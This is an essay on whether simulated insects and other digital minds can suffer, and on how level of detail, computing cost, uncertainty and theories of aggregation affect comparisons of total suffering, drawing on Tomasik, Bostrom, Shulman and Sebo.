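Here A is the number of aphids and L the number of ladybirds. Aphids multiply at rate r, ladybirds eat them at a rate set by k and turn them into new ladybirds at a rate set by c, and ladybirds die at rate m. A computer updates two numbers, whether the field has a thousand aphids or a trillion. The term kAL stands for aphids being eaten alive, perhaps millions a day, but the program contains no individual aphids.

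Such summaries can require far less information than a full description. Vazza calculated in earlier work that roughly 10^17 bits are enough to describe statistically how matter spread through the universe on the largest scales, compared with the 10^124 bits needed to describe everything in it.

When someone walks into the field, the program can create a few hundred aphids to match the current numbers, then delete them when she leaves. Another option is to have one simulated animal stand for many, a compromise that ecologists also use. If an aphid with a weight of 10,000 gets eaten, the count drops by 10,000.

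The table is for a virtual Earth with 8 billion simulated people and 10^19 insects, assuming that each person could see at most 100 insects at any moment and that every insect brain takes as much computing to simulate as the point-neuron fly's.

| What the program does about insects | Insects modelled as individuals | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Computes every atom of every insect | 10^19 | 10^57 |
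| Gives every insect a point-neuron brain | 10^19 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Gives one brain to every million insects | 10^13 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Gives a brain only to insects that someone could see | at most 8 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Uses population equations, and simple rules of movement for insects in view | none with a brain | very few |

Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run the world in every row except the first, so we can infer almost nothing from its size about how many simulated insects exist. All five worlds could look alike to the people in them, but the number of insects with a simulated nervous system ranges from 10^19 to none, depending on how hard the programmer worked to save computing power.

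A simulator would have good reason to take shortcuts. By the estimates Bostrom cites for the human brain, simulating 8 billion people would take between 8 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^26 operations per second. Giving every insect a brain would take at least 250 times as much computing as all the people together, whereas simulating only the insects in view would add at most 2%. Even those may not need brains. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that it isn't clear how much less computing people without experiences would take than real ones, a remark quoted in Gualeni's *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes* (2021). A person in the simulation can be questioned, befriended and married, so a fake one would have to be very good. A fake fly could be much simpler, because most people only see a fly land on something and leave.

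The amount of detail needed also depends on who counts as an observer. If only people count, the program can store a swallow hunting over a deserted lake, and the midges it eats, as a line in a table. If the program simulates the swallow's eyes and brain, it also has to supply midges for the swallow to see, and perhaps a lake full of smaller creatures for the midges. A programmer who wanted realistic birds could end up simulating many insects that no person would ever look at.

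## Does simulating the same animal in finer detail add suffering?

Suppose three programs simulate the same fruit fly landing on a hot lamp. The first is a point-neuron model. The second computes the electrical activity in every branch of every neuron, along with the chemistry of the synapses. The third computes every atom in the fly. To an observer, the three flies look identical as they land, jerk their legs and take off again. But the second program needs at least 8,500 times as much computing as the first, and the third needs about 5 × 10^27 times as much as the first.

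If suffering rose in proportion to computing, and the point-neuron fly suffered as much as a living one, the atomic fly would suffer 500 million times as much as all the insects on Earth would if each landed on a hot lamp. Hardly anyone would accept that. It is harder to say whether the atomic fly suffers somewhat more than the point-neuron fly, suffers exactly as much, or is only more likely to suffer at all. For simplicity, we assume that living flies are sentient and that some program could be.

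### If only one level matters

Tomasik, writing on the website Reducing Suffering, proposes that if you couldn't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, the two deserve equal moral weight. Your body copies genes, pumps ions and manages your blood sugar without your noticing. If something else did that work and sent the same signals to the conscious parts of your brain, you would feel no different. By the same reasoning, one equation could replace the trillions of atoms in a simulated fly's neuron, provided it made the neuron fire at the right moments. A burn would feel the same to the fly, so simulating the atoms would add no suffering.

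The atomic program may contain a fly's nervous system even though nothing in its code refers to neurons. Tomasik has some trouble accepting that it contains a mind, since it only updates a very long list of positions. But a living brain also consists of particles following simple rules, and the mind appears only in the larger pattern, much as a picture can appear in rows of typed characters.

Choosing the right level of detail is hard. If suffering depends on chemical signals that the point-neuron model leaves out, the crude fly feels nothing and the other two suffer equally. Tomasik conceded in 2016 that his test doesn't settle how much detail a copy of your brain needs before it counts as you. Matching inputs and outputs doesn't settle it either. If engineers replace larger and larger parts of a brain with anything that gives the same outputs, they eventually end up with a giant table that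 lists the right response to every situation. Tomasik thinks such a table probably wouldn't be conscious, because it only looks up answers. Some of the inner workings must therefore matter, but he sees no sharp boundary between those and the rest. He suggests that the details we dismiss while searching for something essential may be what we were looking for.

On some biological views, all three flies feel nothing. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue that consciousness can arise in many kinds of material, but acknowledge that recent critics, including Seth, think humanlike consciousness might need our particular biology. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, asks whether the right organisation would be enough to make a system of beer cans and string conscious. If feeling requires living cells, simulating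 every atom wouldn't produce it, because the computer would still contain only numbers that describe cells.

### Detail as evidence

Someone who thinks suffering depends on what happens at one level of detail, but doesn't know which level, has a reason to worry more about flies simulated in finer detail. An accurate atomic model includes everything that happens at every level above the atoms, so it is unlikely to leave out the process that suffering requires. The extra detail makes suffering more likely, but not more severe.

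The undecided person from earlier, whose probabilities are made up, gave the point-neuron fly a 1% chance of including whatever makes flies sentient, and gave 60% to an emulation with a fly's chemistry, learning and body. Going from the first to the second therefore multiplies the expected suffering by 60. Simulating every atom could raise the probability to 100% at most, which would less than double the expected suffering while taking more than 10^20 times as much computing. If she is roughly right, most of the moral difference that added detail can make comes well before the atomic level.

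A more detailed simulation isn't necessarily better evidence of consciousness. Tomasik suggests on Reducing Suffering that a digital brain is more likely to be conscious if it is a good scientific hypothesis about how real brains work. One way to score a hypothesis is to add the bits needed to describe it to the bits needed to correct its errors, with a lower total being better. The giant table of responses scores badly because it has to store every answer. Tomasik doesn't apply the test to an atomic fly, but that would score badly too, since its starting positions and velocities alone take about 2 × 10^22 bits. The wiring of the point-neuron fly needs only roughly a billion. A good explanation of an animal's behaviour may therefore leave out most of its physical detail. A bad score doesn't show that a model feels nothing, however, because Tomasik means the test only as a way of recognising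 some conscious minds.

Tomasik thinks there is no fact to discover about which level of detail matters, although treating detail as evidence assumes there is one. In his view, once we know everything the particles do, the only remaining question is how much we care about a process like that. It then makes little sense to say that the crude fly has a 1% chance of suffering, so he needs another way to express his doubts about it.

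### A little suffering in a crude fly

Tomasik proposes instead that suffering comes in degrees, depending on how well a system matches what we mean by the word. If you take away a person's abilities one at a time, beginning with language, you eventually reach something that matters no more than a rock. He sees no step at which "the lights go out", so he concludes that the value of a mind is a combination of many smaller parts. He says a dog might matter at least half as much as a human, a chicken a quarter as much and an insect 1/150 as much, though he is "just making up numbers". A fly simulated with point neurons would presumably rank lower on this scale than a living fly.

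Detail below the level of neurons may also matter. In his Reducing Suffering essay on brain size, Tomasik observes that a living brain moves neurotransmitters, pumps ions and reads genes, none of which happens in an emulation that stops at neurons. He thinks both brains plausibly deserve significant moral weight, but that giving the emulation less wouldn't be wrong. An atomic simulation would include the missing processes and so narrow the difference in weight.

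A 1% chance of full suffering and a certainty of 1% as much suffering give the same expected total, but the possible outcomes differ. If a million crudely simulated flies each suffer 1% as much as a living fly, the program definitely contains as much suffering as 10,000 living flies. If there is instead a 1% chance that flies of this kind suffer as much as living ones, the program probably contains no suffering but might contain a million flies' worth. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes would worry more about the second program.

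General anaesthesia is an awkward case for the idea that consciousness comes in degrees. An anaesthetised patient's brain still has most of the parts of a conscious brain and does many of the same things, yet the patient seems to feel nothing at all. Tomasik is unsure what to make of this, and wonders whether the drugs only block the highest levels of pain processing, which could remember or report the pain, while the lower levels are still in agony. If the patient really feels nothing, a model could also match a brain in most respects without feeling anything.

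It is also unclear what a small degree of suffering would be like. It could be a faint pain, or a severe pain that is barely conscious. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether pains of the same intensity can differ in how conscious they are. A model can also become more like a fly without becoming more like something in pain. Adding the fly's digestion, for example, probably doesn't make the burn any worse.

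### Measure and thick wires

People who discuss these questions on internet forums sometimes say that a mind has more or less "measure". In mathematics, measure is a general term for length, area and volume. A mind's measure is how much of it there is, as opposed to what it is like. Two identical flies would have twice the measure of one. The fractional experiences that Bostrom described, such as 0.85 of a mind on unreliable hardware, could also count as measures.

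One argument for measure uses encryption. Suppose a programmer scrambles the memory of a computer that is simulating a fly, so that finding the fly's neurons takes a decoding program. The more heavily she scrambles it, the longer the decoding program gets. It would be arbitrary to pick a length at which the fly stops existing, so some forum writers say that the fly's measure gradually falls. By the same logic, a mind has more measure if there are more ways to find it in the hardware.

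An engineer could rebuild the circuit that runs the simulated fly with every wire twice as thick. Twice as many electrons would carry each signal, but the signals would be the same. If more ways to find a mind means more of it, the thicker circuit contains more of the fly's mind, because either half of every wire would be enough to read the signals. Theories that tie consciousness to the energy in an electric field could lead to a similar result for a different reason. On such theories, though, the simulation's level of detail would matter only by changing the currents in the machine.

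The forum post *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* objects that the thick computer runs the same program as the thin one, so it orders the same number of dishes of Chinese food and is no more selfish. A programmer could make it measure its own wires and give its own desires more weight when the wires are thick, but then her added instruction would explain the extra concern, with no need to suppose any extra experience.

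This is good evidence that thick wires don't make a pain more intense. It is weaker evidence about how much pain there is, because a fly with an identical copy in the next room wouldn't leave the lamp any sooner either. Tomasik also argues on Reducing Suffering that a computer made of Lego doesn't already contain millions of minds just because someone could build at least millions of microscopic computers from its atoms. If it did, a tiny creature stubbing its toe would be a catastrophe, because someone could in principle rearrange its universe into vast numbers of creatures stubbing their toes.

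Counting operations rather than the amount of matter avoids this problem, but it gives an absurd total for the fly simulated atom by atom, because most of those operations simulate the movement of water. Counting only the operations that carry the mind would require deciding which ones those are, which brings back the question of which level matters. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), the researcher Luke Muehlhauser gives another reason not to count operations. He wouldn't care about a machine that imitated a human brain with a giant table of responses, even if it needed far more operations than the brain.

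The table shows what each view implies for the three flies, with the suffering of a living fly set at 1. The percentages are the undecided person's, and the degrees of match reuse her numbers for comparison. The amount the point-neuron fly suffers is x.

| View | Point neurons | Detailed cells | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the firing of neurons matters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suffering also requires the cells' chemistry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
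| Detail is evidence | 1% chance of 1 | 60% chance of 1 | up to 100% chance of 1 |
| Suffering comes in degrees of match | 0.01 | 0.6 | up to 1 |
| Suffering grows with the number of operations | x | at least 8,500x | 5 × 10^27x |

### Suffering in the atoms themselves

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik considers whether atoms matter in their own right, and not only as parts of a fly. He was sceptical at first, but he now accepts that simple physical events, such as two particles repelling each other, could together deserve a lot of moral weight.

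Tomasik compares the roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms in the observable universe with the 10^10 humans on Earth. If a hydrogen atom has more than 10^−70 times the sentience of a person, hydrogen suffers more in total than humanity does. To explain why an atom's sentience might not be zero, he compares a hand that withdraws from a hot stove by reflex with two protons that repel each other. At the most abstract level, both follow the rule "if this condition holds, move away". The burn becomes conscious when its effects spread widely through the brain. The protons' repulsion can also affect its surroundings and leave lasting traces, although most people would say that neither the protons nor the reflex itself feels anything. Tomasik finds it hard to say at what point a process becomes too simple to matter.

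He calls his arguments weak and doesn't let their conclusion decide all his priorities. He suggests giving 25% of his effort to the most speculative possibilities, including physics, 40% to future digital minds, 25% to insects and similar creatures, and 10% to animals whose suffering is clear. One of his reasons is the two-envelopes problem: physics outweighs everything if human suffering is the fixed unit, but human suffering outweighs physics if physics is the fixed unit. He also distrusts arguments of this form because one can invent countless improbable ideas with enormous stakes, each of which seems to outweigh everything else.

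If atoms do count, an atomic simulation of a fly involves both the fly's simulated atoms and the computer's real ones. Tomasik doesn't discuss this case directly, but he does consider the possibility that we live in a simulation. Most of the physics we seem to see might then not exist, because the simulators would have left it out to save computing power, but the universe containing the computer would still have plenty of physics.

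The computer's real atoms would usually matter far more than the simulated ones. On Bostrom's planet-sized computer, simulating a single atom in real time takes about 10^26 atoms of hardware. Even if a simulated atom suffers as much as a real one, simulating it adds almost nothing to the suffering already in the hardware. The planet's atoms would have existed without the computer, so building it would change total suffering mainly by changing what those atoms do.

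Muehlhauser's main objection is that concepts become useless if they apply to everything to some degree. He calls Tomasik's position a special case of "pan-everythingism about everything". He agrees with Tomasik that there is no sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, but there is no sharp line around furniture either, and nobody thinks an electron is furniture to a tiny degree. Similarly, someone who loves brutalist buildings in Ukraine has no reason to feel slightly fond of sea slugs, even though a slug must resemble a building in some respect.

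Tomasik replies that tiny degrees of resemblance matter to anyone who is trying to maximise something. If a machine whose only goal is to make as many tables as possible had to choose between one table and an unimaginably large number of electrons, the right choice would depend on whether an electron counts as a table to any degree. That is true, but an electron may not count as a table at all. Tomasik guesses that an electron fits the concept "conscious" about 0.01% as well as a perfect example would. If that were its moral weight, about 10,000 electrons would matter as much as one human. He doesn't claim this and has no numerical estimate of the weight, but the example shows that how well something fits a concept can't simply be treated as its moral weight.

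His view also gives little help in comparing simulations. A fly on a hot lamp and a fly on a cool leaf contain about the same number of atoms, which all attract and repel one another. Tomasik isn't sure whether repulsion is worse than attraction, and suggests that any net force might be a sign of dissatisfaction. If so, the atoms in the fly on the leaf may suffer nearly as much as those in the one on the lamp.

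### A detailed model of nothing

A fly that died a second ago has almost the same atoms in almost the same places as a living one. Simulating it atom by atom takes just as much computing, but the simulated fly is dead too. An attempt to simulate a living fly could have the same result if the modeller guesses the starting positions wrongly. If many of the proteins in the nerve membranes are in the wrong places, the neurons may never fire, and there might be no animal in the program to suffer.

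A fly simulated with a point-neuron model fitted to recordings from living flies might leave the lamp at the right moment, with the right neurons firing in the right order. If suffering depends on that pattern of firing, the simple model could suffer while the atomic one felt nothing. Matching the fly's behaviour isn't enough for this, since a short rule could also make a simulated fly leave the lamp. The model has to be accurate about whatever produces the feeling. In Ye's compressed fly, most of the individual firings changed but the overall activity hardly did. Whether it was a good copy for moral purposes depends on whether feelings depend on the exact firings or the overall activity.

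So the number of atoms or molecules in a model is a poor guide to how likely it is to suffer. Someone who is undecided might reasonably assign a higher probability of suffering to a modest model built on good data about neurons and synapses than to an atomic model full of guesses.

An inaccurate model isn't necessarily less painful, either. The injured flies in Neely's experiment fled from ordinary warmth because their nerve cords had lost some of their inhibition. If modellers mislabelled enough inhibitory synapses as excitatory, a simulated fly that could feel might find the same warmth painful throughout the simulation.

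## With a fixed amount of computing, do many simple minds hold more suffering than a few detailed ones?

Someone with one large computer could use it to simulate a single detailed honeybee or a vast number of crude ones, but not both. A bigger brain or a more detailed model may hold more suffering, but it also takes computing that could have run other minds. To find which program contains the most suffering in total, they would have to compare how fast suffering and the computing required each rise with brain size and detail.

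### Moral weight against running cost

Suppose a mind with n neurons has a moral weight proportional to n^a, where a is the scaling exponent, and takes a number of operations per second proportional to n^b. A computer that performs C operations per second can then run a number of such minds proportional to C / n^b. Multiplying by the weight of each gives

total suffering ∝ C × n^a / n^b = C × n^(a−b)

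where ∝ means "is proportional to". If a is below b, the total shrinks as the minds get larger, so small brains hold more suffering. If a is above b, large brains do. A faster computer increases the total but doesn't change which size of brain holds the most.

If every neuron took the same amount of computing, b would be exactly 1. But a human neuron has about 11,600 synapses, assuming 10^15 in the whole brain, and a fly neuron has about 400. If the program updates every synapse at every step, a human neuron takes about 29 times as much computing as a fly neuron, and b is roughly 1.25. (With a lower estimate of 7,000 synapses per human neuron, b is 1.2.) If the program computes a synapse only when a signal passes through it, most of the computing goes into updating the neurons themselves, which takes about 100,000 operations per second for each one. If neurons fire four times a second on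 average, and each signal through a synapse takes one operation, a human neuron takes only 1.44 times as much computing as a fly neuron, and b is about 1.03.

One simulated human therefore takes as much computing as 740,000 flies with the more efficient program, or 15 million with the other. The table shows the flies' total suffering, with the human's set at 1. It assumes that the simulated flies and human are equally likely to be sentient, and that each suffers at the same fraction of the worst it can feel.

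| Weighting rule | Exponent (a) | Flies' total if b is 1.03 | Flies' total if b is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 0 | 740,000 | 15 million |
| Square root | 0.5 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Linear | 1 | 1.4 | 29 |
| Faster than linear | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Even linear weighting slightly favours the flies, because it gives every neuron the same weight and a fly's neurons take less computing to run. With the more efficient program, though, the advantage is too small to rely on. The undecided person whose made-up probabilities appeared earlier gives living flies a 30% chance of being sentient and is presumably sure that humans are. If her other doubts apply equally to both simulations, the flies' total falls from 1.4 to about 0.4, which is less than the human's.

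The formula also applies to brains smaller than a fly's. With the square-root rule and the thriftier program, roundworms with 300 neurons would hold nearly 30 times as much suffering as flies for the same computing, if they were as likely to be sentient. Most people think they are less likely. Allowing for that, the quantity to compare is

p(n) × n^(a−b)

where p(n) is the probability that a mind with n neurons is sentient. If a is below b, making the minds smaller increases the expected total until p starts to fall faster than the savings grow. The worst size is therefore likely to be one at which sentience is already in serious doubt.

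Shulman and Bostrom describe the same choice without algebra, for minds ranging from insect-like or even thermostat-like ones to superintelligences that do more computing than all of humanity. If welfare grows more slowly than the computing a mind needs, vast numbers of tiny minds have the greatest total welfare. If it grows faster, a few giant minds do. Human-sized minds would have the greatest total only if this relationship had a threshold or kink near the size of the human brain, which they think would be a suspicious coincidence. They add that many theories of consciousness, when made specific enough to program, seem to imply that extremely small systems are conscious.

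### Paying for detail

Simulating a fly in more detail takes more computing but adds no neurons. If a more detailed model needs k times as much computing, the computer can run only 1/k as many copies. The expected total suffering therefore rises only if the detail multiplies the probability or degree of suffering in each copy by more than k.

For the undecided person, a fly whose chemistry, learning and body are properly emulated is 60 times as likely to suffer as a point-neuron fly. If that emulation takes 8,500 times as much computing, point-neuron flies hold about 140 times as much expected suffering for the same amount of computing. The sceptic gave the point-neuron model only a one in 10,000 chance of being good enough. Even if he gave the detailed model a 60% chance, which is 6,000 times as high, the point-neuron flies would still hold slightly more expected suffering.

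Adding detail is more likely to increase the expected total of suffering when the detail takes less computing. Dividing each neuron into five compartments and computing the shape of its electrical pulses takes about 40 times as much computing as the point-neuron model. This would increase the expected total if it raised the undecided person's probability that the simulation can feel from 1% to more than 40%. That isn't absurd for someone who thinks feeling depends on electrical activity within single neurons. But a probability can't exceed 100%, so for a person who starts at 1%, it can rise at most 100-fold.

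Simulating every atom costs more than 10^27 times as much as the point-neuron model. Suppose someone is certain that atomic flies suffer and thinks there is only a one in 10^20 chance that crude flies do, which is about the chance of tossing 66 heads in a row. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run 10^4 atomic flies or 5 × 10^31 crude ones. The expected numbers of suffering flies are

atomic flies: 10^4 × 1 = 10^4

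crude flies: 5 × 10^31 × 10^−20 = 5 × 10^11

The crude flies hold 50 million times as much expected suffering as the atomic flies. The atomic flies would hold more only if the chance that crude flies suffer were below 2 × 10^−28.

### A single gamble on a tiny chance

This would be unremarkable if each crude fly had an independent chance of being sentient. By the law of large numbers, about 500 billion flies would then almost certainly suffer, and anyone would worry more about them than about 10,000 flies. But the crude flies all run the same program, so they share a single chance. Almost certainly none of them suffer, and the expected total of 500 billion comes from a tiny chance that all 5 × 10^31 do.

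Suppose each program runs on its own planet-sized computer, and someone can switch off only one. If she chooses by expected total suffering, she switches off the crude flies. This almost certainly prevents no suffering, and it leaves running 10,000 flies that she knows are suffering.

Her decision also depends on the assumed chance of one in 10^20. If the chance were one in 10^30, the crude flies' expected total would be only 50, and she should switch off the atomic ones. No experiment or argument could show which figure is closer to the truth.

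Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it lets a tiny probability of something enormous outweigh a certainty of something merely large. A well-known example is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named. *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, by the philosopher Jeff Sebo (2023), retells it with a mugger who asks for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow. You doubt that he will, so you refuse, and he keeps raising his offer. You should eventually hand over the $10, by ordinary expected-value reasoning, if the promised sum grows faster than your trust in him shrinks and you never think it impossible that he will pay.

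There are several ways to respond, and all of them have a cost.

Another option is to accept fanaticism. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended it in a 2022 paper, partly with an argument that proceeds in small steps. Suppose 10,000 flies are certain to suffer. A 50% chance that 26,000 flies suffer seems slightly worse. Halving the chance again and multiplying the number of flies by another 2.6 seems slightly worse still. After 66 such steps, the chance is about one in 10^20 and the number of flies is about what the planet-sized computer could run. If every step makes things worse, this tiny chance is worse than the certain suffering of 10,000 flies. To reject that conclusion, one has to find a step that doesn't make things worse, or deny that a series of changes for the worse must end in something worse than the start. Those who accept it have to direct their efforts at whatever possibility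 involves the largest numbers, however improbable it is.

Another response is to treat all chances below some cutoff, such as one in a million, as zero. But small chances can add up. Suppose ten million programmers each write a different kind of program, and each program independently has a one in two million chance of suffering. About five of the programs will probably suffer, but someone who applies the cutoff to each program ignores them all. If she applies it to the whole group instead, she has to decide which programs belong to the group.

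Birch uses a less numerical cutoff, treating an animal as a sentience candidate only if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, find it unclear where that line falls. Birch dismisses the idea that plants or bacteria are sentient as speculative but takes midbrain-based theories seriously, and the two philosophers aren't convinced that the evidence separates these views so clearly.

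A third option is to cap how bad any amount of suffering can be. If a trillion suffering flies are already nearly as bad as things can get, 5 × 10^31 of them are only slightly worse, and a tiny chance of that many no longer outweighs the certainty of a trillion. However, if the world already contains a lot of suffering, a cap also means that a million more victims make almost no difference. How bad it is to burn a fly on Earth would also depend on how many flies are suffering on distant planets.

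The last response is to distrust the probability itself. Nobody measures a chance of one in 10^20. People write it to mean "almost certainly not", and multiplying it by the number of flies treats it as more precise than it is. This seems to describe what people are doing accurately, but it leaves them without an alternative. The same objection applies to the undecided person's 1%, and if she can't use that number either, she has no way to compare a million simulated flies with one injured mouse.

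### The rebugnant conclusion

Many tiny minds could also outweigh a few large ones if everyone were certain that all of them were sentient. Derek Parfit showed how this can happen with people alone. In Sebo's version, a million people each have a million units of pleasure. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, because there are twice as many of them and they are almost as happy. Four million people with 999,998 units each seem better again. Eventually the series reaches an immense population whose lives are barely worth living, but who have far more pleasure in total than the first million. Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that this final population is better than the first.

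Replacing the last population with ants gives what Sebo calls the rebugnant conclusion. On this view, we should create a larger number of ants rather than some humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total, other things being equal. Sebo assumes classical utilitarianism, on which the right act produces the most pleasure and the least pain in total. He also assumes that animals with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare, so he doesn't rely on the equal-weight rule. Even if each ant feels very little, a large enough number of them can have more pleasure in total than the humans.

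The argument also applies to suffering. A computer simulating enough slightly uncomfortable flies could contain more suffering than one simulating a person being tortured.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the conclusion in theory. They could avoid it by denying that pleasure is all that matters, that the world with the greatest total is best, or that people must always bring about the best world, but he considers these options worse than accepting it. In practice, he expects humans to avoid it for now. People know how to give other people good lives, but most insects produce many young that die soon after hatching, and nobody knows how to ensure that an insect's life is good on balance. Humanity also has to survive to create a better world for anyone later.

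Neither of these practical reasons helps much with simulations. A programmer decides how many simulated insects hatch and what happens to them, so she could give them good lives more easily than a conservationist could help real insects, but she could just as easily give them terrible ones.

With microbes, Sebo combines tiny amounts of welfare with tiny probabilities and calls the result "Pascal's bugging". He considers a choice between some number of future mammals, a quintillion (10^18) times as many insects and a septillion (10^24) times as many microbes. Even if each microbe almost certainly feels nothing, its expected welfare could be large enough for the microbes to come first. The calculation is the same for distant future people who are sure to be sentient but unlikely ever to exist. He thinks it more plausible that microbes have too little expected welfare to come first than that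 they have none at all. He also points out that not knowing how to help microbes is a reason to ignore them only if people have no such knowledge at all. If people know a little, their uncertainty adds another small number to the multiplication.

Artificial minds raise the same issue on a larger scale. If humans spread beyond the Earth, they could build habitats for people and animals, or solar-powered networks of artificial minds. Sebo expects the networks to allow a much larger population. Each artificial mind might be less likely to be sentient and have less capacity for welfare than an animal, but there could be enough of them to hold more welfare in total. He concludes that the best future population will probably be either a much larger population of much smaller beings or a much smaller population of much larger ones, rather than a population of beings like us. The formula gives the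 same two outcomes when a and b differ.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show how easily a similar result follows for living insects. If an insect can feel at least a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a human, 10^19 insects matter as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. One can accept that insects should come first, or find this so absurd that one of the assumptions must be false. They take no position on which response is right, but they press those who accept the assumptions to be frank about where they lead. They think Sebo approaches a radical conclusion in his work and then retreats to modest advice. They would like him to say whether he would save a human stranger or ten million ants from a runaway trolley.

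It can be reasonable to reject an assumption because of what it implies, since people are often more certain about a particular case than about any general principle. But here people have a stake in the verdict. Sebo points out that a population of human-sized minds would look like a repugnant conclusion to a small group of giant minds, and like a few greedy monsters to a huge population of tiny ones.

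### Minds built to be efficient

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose, so that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom use the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into its own well-being. Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways, one of which is needing fewer resources to stay alive. If the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life.

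Another is to leave out parts of the brain that contribute little to feeling. A lot of human cortex processes fine visual detail, but blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. A designer who left out that cortex could presumably run an equally aware mind with less computing.

A designer could also go beyond the range of feelings that evolution produced. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the worst pains are more intense than the greatest pleasures because a fire can take all of an animal's future offspring in moments, while no single meal or mating brings a gain nearly as large. A designer could make pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst torture. Shulman and Bostrom are mainly interested in happiness, but they note that misery far outside human experience might also be possible.

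Simulating flies or humans probably wouldn't produce the most suffering possible on a given computer, because both brains evolved to do many things besides feel pain. A small program designed around suffering, or one that happened to resemble such a design, might produce more on the same computer. The exponents can't be used to estimate how much, because they come from comparing the brains of real animals.

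The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans, individually and through their numbers. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that gets more well-being from resources than any human can, but one of their reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds will be numerous. A trillion simulated flies might together outweigh a human, although no single fly comes close. The distinction matters to anyone who doubts that small harms add up, but not to a total utilitarian.

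If efficient minds had the strongest claim to every resource, humans would be left with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. The third is almost as good as the second by utilitarian standards. Humans would do nearly as well under the third as under the first, because digital minds could make the economy many orders of magnitude larger.

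We can get a split like this by giving less weight to extra well-being in a group that already has a lot. If we add up the square roots of each group's total well-being, and digital minds get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit of resources as humans do, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. If we use logarithms instead, each group gets half. The split also depends on how we define the groups, since counting flies and worms as two groups rather than one would change every group's share.

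### Does suffering add up?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for a vast audience. Most people think the station should rescue him, however many viewers there are. This suggests that small harms to many people sometimes can't together outweigh a large harm to one. Philosophers call views of this kind limited aggregation. Under these views, harms usually do add up when they are close enough in size, so saving a thousand people from losing a leg could matter more than saving one life.

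Whether limited aggregation favors the human over the flies depends on how bad a fly's pain is. Under the equal-weight rule, a fly in agony is harmed as much as a human in agony, so the flies' suffering adds up in full. Under the linear rule, six days of a fly's suffering matter about as much as one second of equally intense human suffering. A believer in limited aggregation could then say that no number of flies outweighs one tortured person.

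The view helps much less when the owner has to choose between crude and detailed flies. If the crude flies suffer at all, each one might suffer as much as an atomic fly, so the harms are the same size and add up. Some versions of the view avoid this by discounting each individual's complaint by the chance that it will suffer. A crude fly with a one in 10^20 chance of being sentient then has hardly any complaint, and no number of such flies outweighs one atomic fly. Discounting would also avoid fanaticism, but it could permit serious harm. If a factory exposed everyone on Earth to an independent one in a million chance of death to make a slightly better shampoo, each person's complaint would be tiny, but about 8,000 people would die.

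Critics of limited aggregation also argue by small steps. One person in agony for a year seems less bad than a hundred people in very slightly milder agony for a year, which in turn seems less bad than 10,000 people in slightly milder pain still. Enough of these steps lead to the conclusion that a faint itch in a huge number of people is worse than one person's year of agony. A defender can say that the comparison fails somewhere in the middle, but it is hard to name a step where a tiny reduction in pain makes so much difference.

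A simpler proposal is that harms below some threshold don't add up at all. But if a simulated fly's pain were below the threshold, running ten million suffering flies would be no worse than running ten, which is hard to believe if each of them feels something. Another option is to let the flies' pains add up among themselves but never outweigh a human's. Someone who adopted this ranking to keep large numbers of flies from dominating her decisions, and who also used ordinary expected-value reasoning, would become fanatical about human suffering. She would accept certain agony for every fly on the planet-sized computer to avoid a one in 10^20 chance of a human in agony.

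On many rights-based views, a person may keep what is hers, and nobody may take it from her, even if others would benefit from it more. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this blocks the demand to hand everything to super-beneficiaries, but they think ordinary commitments such as an equal basic income and equal votes would still cause problems. If digital minds reproduce quickly and have the same entitlements as humans, they could exhaust the budget and win every election.

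A rights-based view might naturally hold that nobody may create a suffering mind just to use it. If simulated flies have rights, this would count against running either the crude ones or the detailed ones. But a person who can stop only one of two programs still has to decide which, and Sebo argues that under any theory with a duty to help others or avoid harming them, people will face choices between many small beings and a few large ones. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong add that rights may not guarantee humans priority. If humans come before ants because they are more rational and have richer emotions, then a future mind that exceeds us in these respects might come before us.

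The problem remains even if morality is about making existing people happy rather than making new happy people. That view might remove the reason to fill a computer with happy simulated flies, but many who hold it also think we have strong reasons not to create lives that are bad on the whole. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this asymmetrical view implies we should accept large losses for humans to avoid creating digital minds with enormously negative welfare.

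### Can insects matter just a little?

Some people who worry about insects argue that there are so many of them that either an insect's pain counts for nothing or insects are the most important moral issue in the world. C. S. Lewis wrote something similar about Christianity, that it could be of no importance or of infinite importance, but not of moderate importance. Many people would like to say instead that insects matter somewhat, but not nearly as much as humans.

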